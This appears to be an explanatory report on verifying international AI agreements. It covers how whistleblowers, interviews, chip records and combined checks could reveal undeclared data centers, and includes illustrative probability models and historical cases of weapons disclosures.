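Even if a government hides a data center from satellites and keeps inspectors out, it still needs people to build and run the site. Builders lay the foundations, electricians connect the power, technicians replace broken chips and accountants pay the bills. All of them know about the site whether or not it is declared, so any of them could tell a verifier.

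Baker and colleagues list the kinds of staff who would have information about undeclared AI chips. Each group would know something different.

| People | What they could report | What they might not know |
|---|---|---|
| Builders and electricians | Address, size, power supply and cooling | Who will use the building, and for what |
| Suppliers' staff | Quantities, dates and delivery addresses | Whether the equipment stayed at that address |
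| Technicians and guards | Number and type of chips, and whether they are running | What the chips compute |
| AI researchers and engineers | What the chips compute, and how many work on a job | Where the chips are, if they work remotely |
| Accountants, buyers and lawyers | Payments, contracts and the owners behind shell companies | What is physically in the building |
| Officials and executives | The decision to hide the site | Technical details |

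Many of these people would not realize anything was wrong. An electrician who wires a 30 MW hall has no particular reason to know whether the owner declared it.

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three models to show how many people a large AI project involves. They found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies define contributors differently, so the counts are only roughly comparable. The counts also omit many potential whistleblowers. The GPT-4 figure excludes staff at Microsoft, which helped with the computing infrastructure, and all three probably exclude product teams, suppliers' staff and the people who built and maintained the data centers. The omitted people may be more important for finding an undeclared site than the named contributors, since a researcher can use a cluster for years without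 visiting it.

Scher and colleagues count 470 listed contributors to GPT-5, but only 199 to DeepSeek-V3, 177 to Qwen3 and 168 to Kimi K2, the last three all from Chinese companies. Part of the difference may come from who gets credit. Still, a violator could probably run a serious project with fewer than 200 researchers.

### How likely is it that someone talks?

Suppose that n people know about an undeclared site, and that each has the same chance p of reporting it in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of them reports it is

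P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each insider has a 0.5% chance of reporting in a given year, 500 insiders give about a 92% chance of at least one report within a year, while 50 give only about 22%. A violator therefore gains a lot by keeping the group small. But the chance of a report grows over time, and the same 50 people have about a 53% chance of producing one within three years.

Splitting the chips among many small sites would make them harder to see from above, but would probably involve more landlords, electricians and technicians. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers could remain effective against small clusters, which is an advantage over satellite images.

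Nobody has measured p for a secret data center. If it is 0.05% instead of 0.5%, 500 insiders give only about the same chance of a report as 50 would at 0.5%. A successful report requires an insider to realize that the site is undeclared, be willing to report it and get the message through. If the chances of these are 20%, 5% and 50%, p is 0.5%. A verifier may not be able to do much about willingness, but it could show staff the declaration and give them a safe way to respond. If that raised the chance of realizing to 60% and the chance of getting through to 90%, p would be 2.7%, and 50 insiders would give a 75% chance of a report within a year. These inputs are made up, but a well-designed program could plausibly compensate for a small staff.

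The model's weakest assumption is that insiders decide independently. A state with a secret data center will choose loyal staff, watch them and punish anyone who talks, which lowers everyone's chance of reporting at once. Suppose it is equally likely that these measures worked and p is 0.01%, or that they failed and p is 0.99%. The average p is still 0.5%, but the chance of a report from 500 insiders falls from 92% to 52%. With 5,000 insiders it would still be only 70%, because adding people hardly helps if all of them are too afraid to speak.

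The Soviet Union kept a very large group of people quiet. It ran a biological weapons program for about 15 years after joining the treaty that banned such weapons. Biopreparat, the program's civilian front, employed tens of thousands of people at its peak, but no senior scientist defected until Vladimir Pasechnik did in 1989. If 10,000 people worked there in an average year, one defection in 15 years implies that p, the chance that a given insider reports in a year, was about 0.0007%. At that rate, 500 insiders would give a 0.3% chance of a report each year. This is close to a worst case, because many of the staff did not know the purpose of their work and few could travel abroad. But a government hiding a data center would try to create the same conditions.

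### A program for whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues propose a formal program in which the declaring party agrees to let its staff talk privately with the verifier. The talks would be in person, because Baker and colleagues doubt that encrypted messages would be safe enough when a state can film employees at their keyboards or tamper with their computers. The declaring party would regularly send employees to a building the verifier controls, perhaps an office near their workplace. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long visit would not give a whistleblower away.

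During the visit, employees would check the parts of the declaration that concern their own work. A technician might notice that it lists 40,000 chips in a building where their team installed 50,000. Employees would read the declaration on a computer whose screen neither side's representatives could see. To confirm that employees were shown the same declaration it had received, the verifier would take a cryptographic hash, a short code, calculated from the file, that changes if anyone alters the file.

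Both sides would agree in advance on what employees may report and what the verifier may ask. Employees could describe a suspected violation and explain where to look for evidence, but could not hand over models, data or code. If the verifier started probing for trade secrets, employees could tell their own side.

Large companies have too many staff for the verifier to interview everyone. TSMC and Amazon's cloud division each have around 100,000 employees, so the verifier would mainly meet those most likely to know something. The declaring party could leave out some of these people or send impostors. Baker and colleagues suggest checking names against publications and social media, testing whether interviewees know what someone in their job should know, and judging whether the number of staff is plausible. The verifier could also learn of the deception if an impostor confessed.

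These checks work well for a declared company whose staff are easy to look up. They are less useful for staff at an undeclared site, because the verifier has no reason to ask for those people. The most useful people to interview might therefore be suppliers' staff and people who have recently changed jobs, since they work for known companies but may have been to the undeclared site.

Baker and colleagues suggest encouraging reports through training, public support from political and industry leaders, financial rewards and asylum. They admit that these measures may not be enough against a state that gives each employee only a small part of the information and picks its staff for loyalty.

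### Asylum and protection

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues focuses on protecting people after they report. Article X covers anyone who in good faith provides credible information about a violation, and it explicitly mentions concealed chips and undeclared data centers. The protections extend to employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials, as well as relatives and close associates who are at risk. Governments would have to prevent them from being dismissed, threatened, prosecuted or imprisoned for reporting, and non-disclosure agreements could not block reports. People could report anonymously to the treaty's technical body. Governments would also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, issue travel documents and arrange safe transit.

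Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear informants have no such protection under the NPT or IAEA safeguards. They think the 1951 Refugee Convention might need to be amended or supplemented before reporting an AI violation clearly counted as grounds for asylum. US law offers some precedent for admitting people with sensitive knowledge. A 1949 law allows for up to a hundred defectors a year and their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

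Asylum mostly helps people who can leave the country. A state that arrested a whistleblower at home would violate the treaty, but if that state were the United States or China, it could probably block any response in the Executive Council, just as it could block a challenge inspection.

### Interviews

Interviews can reveal a violation even if every employee is loyal and none would become a whistleblower. Inspectors question people who may want to hide something, and look for mistakes and contradictions. For example, they could ask ten technicians separately which buildings they service, who delivered the last shipment of chips and where a former colleague works now. Lying is harder for ten people than for one, because their answers to questions they did not expect have to match.

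Employees can rehearse their answers, however, and Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well interviews would work against practiced liars. Better lie detectors might help, but the researchers do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse the technology. They would also limit interviews to a narrow set of agreed topics, which would protect secrets but make the questions easier to predict.

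Scher and colleagues propose that American and Chinese officials interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics or now work on related ones. The researcher's home state could oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. This might reassure that state, but few people would reveal a state secret in front of their own government. The private meetings that Baker and colleagues propose seem more useful for finding undeclared sites.

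Inspectors can struggle to arrange private interviews even when they have a legal right to them. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqis without officials present, inside or outside the country. By early March 2003 the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons left, so the people who refused were probably afraid rather than hiding something.

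Interviewers also have to know whom to ask. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring where key researchers work. This looks feasible because they estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. If 50 specialists left these companies in one year and nobody could say where they had gone, their former colleagues would be worth interviewing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western publications on nuclear fission had suddenly stopped, and he correctly inferred that secret work on a bomb was under way.

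### What insiders have revealed before

Four well-known disclosures about weapons programs give some idea of what people can reveal and how long it takes.

| Disclosure | Source | What came out | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona, Israel, 1986 | Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician | An underground plant that separated plutonium for weapons | About 20 years after the plant started up |
| Iraq, 1995 | Hussein Kamel, who had run the country's weapons programs | The loading of biological agents into weapons, and a rushed attempt to build a nuclear bomb | Four years after UN inspections began |
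| Natanz, Iran, 2002 | The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group | A large uranium enrichment plant | About two years after construction began |
| Fordow, Iran, 2009 | American, British and French intelligence | A second enrichment plant, inside a mountain | About three years after construction began |

Vanunu's case is the clearest example of an insider revealing what visitors had missed. American officials had toured Dimona several times in the 1960s without finding the underground plant. Vanunu worked at the site for about nine years, secretly took dozens of photographs and gave them to the *Sunday Times*. (Israel had not joined the NPT, so it had no duty to declare the plant.)

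Kamel's defection prompted Iraq to disclose more even before he told inspectors anything. A few weeks before he fled to Jordan, Iraq had admitted making biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. After he left, the government admitted that it had put them into weapons, and led inspectors to a chicken farm where they found more than half a million pages of documents. Iraq apparently wanted to disclose the information before Kamel did.

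Natanz and Fordow were revealed sooner, before either plant had started enriching uranium, but how much insiders contributed is less clear. The exile group that exposed Natanz said it had sources inside Iran, while some analysts suspect an intelligence service gave it the information. Western intelligence agencies had watched Fordow for years, and Iran told the IAEA about the plant only days before the three governments announced it.

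Even a tip that arrived after two or three years could be too late for AI, because a hidden site could finish a large training run within three years of the start of construction. The table is also biased toward success, because it contains only secrets that came out.

### Paying for information

Paying whistleblowers might bring reports in sooner. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information leads to. It awarded about $600 million in 2023. Since awards cannot exceed 30%, Baker and colleagues infer that whistleblowers contributed to at least $2 billion in fines. *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says the program helped generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade.

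An AI treaty would have trouble copying the SEC's reward program. The SEC can demand a company's records to confirm a tip, and it pays rewards out of fines it has the power to collect. An international verifier could not simply fine the United States or China. Scher and colleagues also warn that a state might see rewards as paying its citizens to defect. Each government could instead pay for tips about companies on its own territory, but that would not expose a site the government itself was hiding.

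### Whistleblower law in late 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has whistleblower rules written for AI companies, but they would rarely apply to an undeclared data center. The rules cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an electrician or accountant would not qualify. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

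Whether a whistleblower channel covers a report also depends on the report's subject. The legislative summary on CalMatters describes an anonymous internal channel for reporting violations of SB 53 or dangers that result from a "catastrophic risk". Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that this term means more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Hiding a cluster does not by itself meet that standard.

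An older California law could be more useful. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it protects employees in any industry who tell a government agency, or someone with authority over them, about what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. If a statute required owners to declare large clusters, omitting one would be a violation, and builders and accountants could report it. But a report to a foreign or international verifier might not be protected, so the statute should explicitly allow it.

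The EU's general whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of the AI Act. Since November 2025, whistleblowers have also been able to report breaches anonymously to the EU's AI Office online. But the act does not require anyone to declare chips or data centers, and it exempts military uses. An insider could report that a company had failed to notify the authorities about a commercial model above the act's training threshold, which might lead investigators to the chips indirectly.

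The US Congress has been considering broader protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues think the act's most important feature is that it protects reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. A report about a secret cluster might qualify if the employee had good reason to think the cluster was dangerous, but the act does not mention undeclared chips or sites.

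The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act comes closest to covering them. It would pay for information about illegal exports. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), and it was before the House in June. PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a summary of the House version, puts the reward at 10% to 30% of any collected fine above $1 million and notes that foreigners would be eligible. A technician in China whose tip about smuggled Nvidia chips led to a $50 million fine could earn $5 million to $15 million.

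Smuggled chips are among the most likely to be missing from a declaration, so these rewards could help a verifier. But the technician would receive nothing if the smuggler was beyond the reach of US authorities and never paid. The act also would not cover chips that someone bought legally and then failed to declare.

### Reprisals, false tips and smaller teams

The biggest obstacle is probably punishment. Israeli agents abducted Vanunu, and he spent 18 years in prison, even though Israel is a democracy. Kamel returned to Iraq in 1996 after the government promised him a pardon, and was killed within days. American AI staff face milder pressure, but speaking out can still be expensive. Sayidali and colleagues report that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press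 coverage.

Because of this difference, Chinese verifiers would probably learn more from whistleblowers about American violations than American verifiers would about Chinese ones. US negotiators might accept that if they expected the United States to comply anyway, but they would have to rely more on other evidence about China.

False tips are another problem. The SEC received more than 18,000 tips in 2023 and gave awards to 68 people, mostly for tips from earlier years. Only a small share of tips ever earns an award. A single false tip can also do serious damage. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used his story to argue for the 2003 invasion. He admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up. A rival government could also plant a false tip to get its inspectors into a sensitive building.

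Baker and colleagues would pay only for tips that someone can confirm independently. An unconfirmed tip can still be very useful, particularly if it names a building that already looks suspicious. The earlier list has 110 suspicious buildings, ten of them undeclared data centers. If insiders report 20% of those ten and false tips name 1% of the other 100, the verifier can expect three tips, two of them true. A building named in a tip would then have about a 67% chance of being an undeclared data center, compared with 9% for a building picked from the list at random, and would be a good choice for a challenge inspection.

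Companies will worry that staff who meet a verifier in private will reveal more than they should. A ban on handing over files reduces the risk, and a data center's address is much less valuable to a competitor than a model is. But an engineer could still describe a better training method from memory, and the employer wouldn't notice because the room is built to keep it from listening.

AI could reduce the number of insiders as it takes on more of the engineering. Suppose a hidden project once needed 300 researchers and 200 builders, technicians and suppliers, but now needs only 20 researchers and still needs the other 200 people. With p at 0.5%, the chance of a report within a year falls from 92% to 67%. It stays that high because the physical work still takes people, and they are the most likely to know where the site is.

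Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train any AI systems they use as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove that training or leave it out, but the people who did so would know about the violation and could report it themselves.

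## How much confidence would the checks give together?

No single check can show that a declaration is complete, so a verifier would have to combine several. How well the combination needs to work depends on how much hidden computing power the agreement can tolerate.

### How much hidden computing power matters

The IAEA sets quantities and deadlines for detecting the loss of nuclear material. It defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for waste. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month if the material could go almost straight into a weapon, within three months if the state would first have to extract it from spent fuel, and within a year for low-enriched uranium. These deadlines roughly match the time a state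 would need to turn each material into a bomb.

Chips have no fixed equivalent, because a small cluster can do as much computation as a large one if it runs for longer. At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. They would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 289. A significant quantity of chips therefore depends on the training limit and on how long a hidden site can run before someone finds it:

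significant quantity = limit in FLOP ÷ (peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × detection time).

| Training limit | H100s that reach it in 90 days | In one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 80 | 26 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 790 | 260 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 7,900 | 2,600 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 79,000 | 26,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, the strictest of which would limit training to 10^24 FLOP, another to 10^25 and two to 10^27. If finding a hidden site took a year, a site with as few as 790 H100s could break the 10^25 limit before it was found. That is far below the 10,000 or so H100s that satellites can find with some confidence. Breaking the 10^27 limit in a year would take at least 79,000 H100s. These figures assume 16-bit calculations. A violator using 8-bit numbers at half of peak speed would need only 40% as many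 chips.

The IAEA meets its detection deadlines by visiting declared plants often enough, but a verifier can't visit a data center it doesn't know about. It could still set a deadline for detecting the diversion of chips. If it compared factory shipments with declarations every 90 days, it would notice a missing shipment within about three months, though it would still have to find the chips.

Some agreements could tolerate almost no undeclared computing power. The draft treaty with the 10^24 limit also bans more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a finished model, an amount 10,000 H100s could complete in seven hours. An agreement meant only to stop one side from gaining a decisive lead could tolerate much more, because a hidden cluster would matter only if it could compete with the declared ones.

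The tolerable amount also shrinks as algorithms improve. If the FLOP needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take about 3.7 × 10^23 in three years. The number of H100s that could train it in 90 days would fall from 3,200 to about 120. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying how much a ban on some kinds of research would slow the decline, but nobody has a good estimate yet.

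### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared work into two tasks. A verifier has to account for everything known data centers do and establish that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. They propose six largely independent layers of verification to cover these tasks and check the declared work. The table shows which layers could directly reveal a hidden site.

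| Layer | How it works | Could it reveal a hidden site? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | No, although chips that need regular permission to run would be useless there | Unsolved security problems; owners may have to replace existing chips |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips | No, because someone has to install them at the site | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
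| Analog sensors | Meters estimate how much the chips are computing, and trusted chips rerun parts of the declared work | No, for the same reason | Probably requires separate clusters that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations in private | Yes | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Yes | Some people lie well |
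| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Yes | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues intend a full version of each layer to be enough on its own. The first three presumably still require some other way to find hidden chips, such as tracking them from the factory.

Of the six layers, mostly the last three would help detect a hidden site, and all three depend at least partly on people. A government can weaken all three at once by picking loyal staff and isolating them. National intelligence is probably the least affected, because hacking and intercepting communications don't require a willing informant. Chip records are especially useful because they come from factories and sellers that the violator may not control. Satellite images also don't depend on the staff, although Baker and colleagues treat them as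 a supplement because they are less robust.

The three layers that can reveal hidden sites are also the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues expect violators to be able to get around the chip features, taps and sensors until there is much more research, whereas whistleblower programs and interviews need little preparation. Better monitoring technology would mostly help a verifier learn more about sites it has already found.

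### What it means to find nothing

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a hidden project of a certain size. It runs three checks. If the project exists, the satellite and electricity search has a 50% chance of finding it, chip records have a 40% chance, and reports from insiders have a 60% chance. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

If the checks fail independently, the chance that all three miss the project is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 12%. When they find nothing, Bayes' rule gives the remaining chance that a hidden project exists:

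chance after the checks = p × m ÷ (p × m + 1 − p),

where p is the chance before the checks and m is the chance that all of them miss. The formula assumes that the verifier clears up any false alarms. With p at 20% and m at 12%, the answer is about 3%. Each check alone is unreliable, but together they cut the chance of a hidden project to about a seventh of what it was.

The checks could share a weakness, though. Perhaps there is a one in four chance that the rival is very good at concealment, in which case all three checks miss the project 84% of the time. It may have built the site inside a working factory, bought the chips before anyone kept records and staffed it with soldiers. Otherwise, the checks work as before, and all three miss 12% of the time. The overall chance of a miss is 0.25 × 84% + 0.75 × 12%, or 30%, and the chance of a hidden project after the checks find nothing is about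 7%.

Repeating the same checks helps much less when they share a weakness. After a second year in which the verifier finds nothing, the chance of a hidden project falls to about 0.4% if the checks fail independently, but only to about 4.5% if they share a weakness. By then, most of the remaining risk comes from a rival that is very good at concealment. A new kind of check that works against such a rival would help more than another year of the old ones.

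The starting estimate matters just as much.

| Chance of a hidden project before the checks | After finding nothing, independent checks | After finding nothing, shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 3% | 7% |
| 50% | 11% | 23% |

Two governments could therefore accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether to trust the declaration. They would also need to specify the size of the undeclared project they have in mind. If the checks have an 80% chance of missing a site with 1,000 H100s, finding nothing lowers a 20% suspicion that one exists to only about 17%. A verifier should report its confidence separately for several sizes, because a single figure would mostly reflect the size it chose.

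Past smuggling is a reason not to set the starting estimate too low. Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that were diverted by smugglers or went missing by the end of 2025. That is less than half its median estimate of the total smuggled into China. The gap suggests that a large number of chips can move without leaving a public trace, though China's government could still declare the smuggled chips under an agreement.

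### Is a few percent good enough?

Whether a 3% or 7% chance of deception is acceptable depends on how bad deception would be compared with having no agreement. Suppose a government thinks being deceived under an agreement would be 20 times as bad as an open race without one. It should accept the agreement only if the chance of deception is below 5%, so 3% is acceptable and 7% is not. If being deceived would be only ten times as bad, both are acceptable. Engineers can improve the estimate of the risk, but they can't decide how bad each outcome would be.

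Daley therefore calls the acceptable amount of doubt a political judgment, as it was in the 1963 dispute over inspections. His test case is an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance, which would give both sides warning without requiring either to stop developing AI. A government can accept more doubt under such an agreement because it keeps working on its own AI and isn't left helpless if the other side cheats. But Daley says verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. If the country in the lead expects even a short lead to become permanent, giving its rival warning would hurt its own position, and it may refuse the agreement however much confidence the checks give.

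Among researchers, Koopmanschap and Barten are the most worried about hidden sites. They think the search for these sites fails first because the other parts of verification depend less on a cluster's size. Monitors at declared sites watch each chip individually, and as a last resort an operator can cut the power. If tracking new chips fails, governments can halt production. There is no similar last resort for finding a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, and two of them, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and one by Aguirre, include no policy for finding hidden capacity. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten don't want researchers to concentrate on detection, because progress there may be harder than on the other problems.

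Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful. Most of the technical methods they reviewed need years of research, but they argue that physical access, such as letting inspectors count the chips, can often substitute for missing technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* similarly argues that inspectors who question employees and examine hardware could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. Both arguments are strong for known laboratories and data centers. To find an unknown site, inspectors would also need access to chip factories, sales records, power companies and former employees.

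Harack and colleagues' scheme covers small data centers as well as large ones, and combines measures for known and hidden sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, these measures include inspectors, cameras, a register of chip locations, satellites, electricity monitoring and protection for whistleblowers. This combination suits the problem of undeclared facilities better than relying on monitors inside the chips, although adding measures helps less if they share a weakness.

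If governments agreed to a pause today, they would probably have to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026). Better verification tools would let governments turn the data centers back on. A shutdown would be extremely expensive, but it would make hidden sites easier to find, since any large AI cluster still running would be suspicious. Once declared sites were running again, a hidden project could blend in with ordinary business.

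### The debate over Plan A

The AI Futures Project designed Plan A on the assumption that some chips would stay hidden. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the United States and China would trace existing chips through customer records, move them to licensed data centers and audit each other's sites. The plan's designers estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of the chips. Assuming the rest go to a secret military project, they calculate that it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

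The 1.5% may be optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain untraced, which is about 5% of the total, although a search backed by both governments should do better than public research.

The undetected 1.5% is also a lot of computing power, about 300,000 of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025. At 40% of peak speed, they could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 96 days and 10^24 in under two and a half hours. A verifier that found 98.5% of the world's chips therefore couldn't enforce any of the training limits discussed above against whoever had the rest. Plan A can tolerate this only because it aims to keep a secret project from overtaking everyone else.

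The estimate of more than a decade is therefore crucial, but it is hard to check. A secret project could copy published research, so it would not have to make every discovery with its own chips. An unexpected breakthrough could also shorten the time. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that this kind of agreement becomes impossible once university-scale hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, since anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. For this reason, Plan A treats the agreement as a way to gain a decade or two for safety research.

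In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to calling such an agreement "trustless" because the two sides would still have to trust the first declarations of computing power, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. Friedman also argues that monitoring can show whether a state is complying but can't give it a reason to continue once the balance of power shifts. The plan's designers estimate about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

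The objection about the first declarations is only partly right. The other side could compare them with chipmakers' records, though these records are weakest for older chips. The point about incentives is harder to answer, because a government that expects its rival to leave the agreement openly in a few years may not be reassured even if the chance of a hidden project is as low as 3%.

Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse, so that the two governments could test the arrangements before depending on them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) also calls for more research and testing to find arrangements that both countries would accept. But if officials visit only declared civilian clusters for the first five years, both governments will have that long to hide chips before anyone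 looks for them. Factories could start recording serial numbers immediately, even if everything else came later.

### Companies and rival states

A government can check its own companies much more effectively than it can check a rival, because it can search their premises and legally order people to hand over evidence. Much of that evidence comes from third parties, such as chip sellers, banks and power companies, so a company would have to corrupt all of them to hide a large site completely.

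Suppose there is a 5% chance that a company has an undeclared site. Subpoenaed records would reveal such a site 90% of the time, insiders 60% and satellite images 50%. If the checks fail independently, they would all miss it only 2% of the time. If none of them finds a site, the chance that one exists falls to about 0.1%. These inputs are also illustrative, but the result is far lower than the 3% to 7% for the rival state because the records are much better and the starting suspicion is lower.

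A company can still exploit the limits of its government's authority, for example by renting chips abroad through a shell company. Regulators may also lack staff or basic information. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of US export controls, a speaker describes the US export agency's enforcement powers as quite limited. The speaker says that checking every data center without knowing where all the data centers and chips are is like looking for a needle in a haystack. A subpoena works best when the regulator knows whom to send it to, so even a domestic regulator needs a register and chip sales records.

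International verifiers could benefit from domestic powers if each government investigated its own companies and shared the results. This would help catch companies that cheat both governments, but it would do little to reveal a government's own secret project. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules properly at home. A foreign verifier could ask to see the original invoices and interview the sellers, but only if the agreement gave it that right.

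### Amnesty for late declarations

An owner who has left chips out of a declaration may want to correct it but fear the penalty. An amnesty would let owners add missing chips by a deadline with little or no punishment, as long as they put the chips under monitoring.

Suppose a company has hidden 5,000 H100s. Keeping them hidden is worth $50 million to the company, but it has a 30% chance of getting caught and paying a $400 million penalty. The expected penalty is $120 million, so hiding the chips has an expected net cost of $70 million. Without an amnesty, confessing costs the full $400 million, and the company stays silent. With an amnesty fee of $20 million, confessing is the better choice. But if the chance of getting caught is only 15%, hiding has an expected net cost of $10 million, and the company stays silent even with the amnesty. An amnesty therefore works best just before the checks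 improve, for example a few months before the verifier first compares declarations with factory records.

The US tax authority used this approach for hidden foreign bank accounts. Between 2009 and 2018, more than 56,000 taxpayers came forward and paid $11.1 billion. They still owed back taxes and penalties, but most could avoid criminal prosecution. Many had good reason to expect to be discovered, because Swiss banks had begun handing over customers' names.

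An amnesty would also make the remaining omissions more suspicious. If owners have left out 1,000 sites, ten of them deliberately, a missing site has a 1% chance of being a deliberate omission. If 90% of the innocent omissions are then corrected and none of the deliberate ones are, 109 sites remain missing, and the chance rises to 9%. After the low response rate in the EU's first round of energy reporting, an amnesty could have separated many of the disorganized operators from any who were hiding something.

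An amnesty should happen only once, with higher penalties afterwards, because owners who expect a new one every few years have less reason to declare on time. It should also cover how owners used their chips, since an owner who would still face prosecution for a forbidden training run would probably keep the whole site secret.

States are harder to persuade, because a government that wants a secret AI project won't give it up to avoid a fine. But some governments might hide chips only as insurance, in case the other side cheats. Such a government might declare them after a few years of good inspection results if it could do so without being accused of a major violation. South Korea's case is somewhat encouraging. In 2004, months after its Additional Protocol took effect, it disclosed past undeclared uranium enrichment experiments. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer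 the country to the UN Security Council. If both the United States and China had held back chips as insurance, they could agree to declare them on the same day, so that neither had to give up its insurance first.
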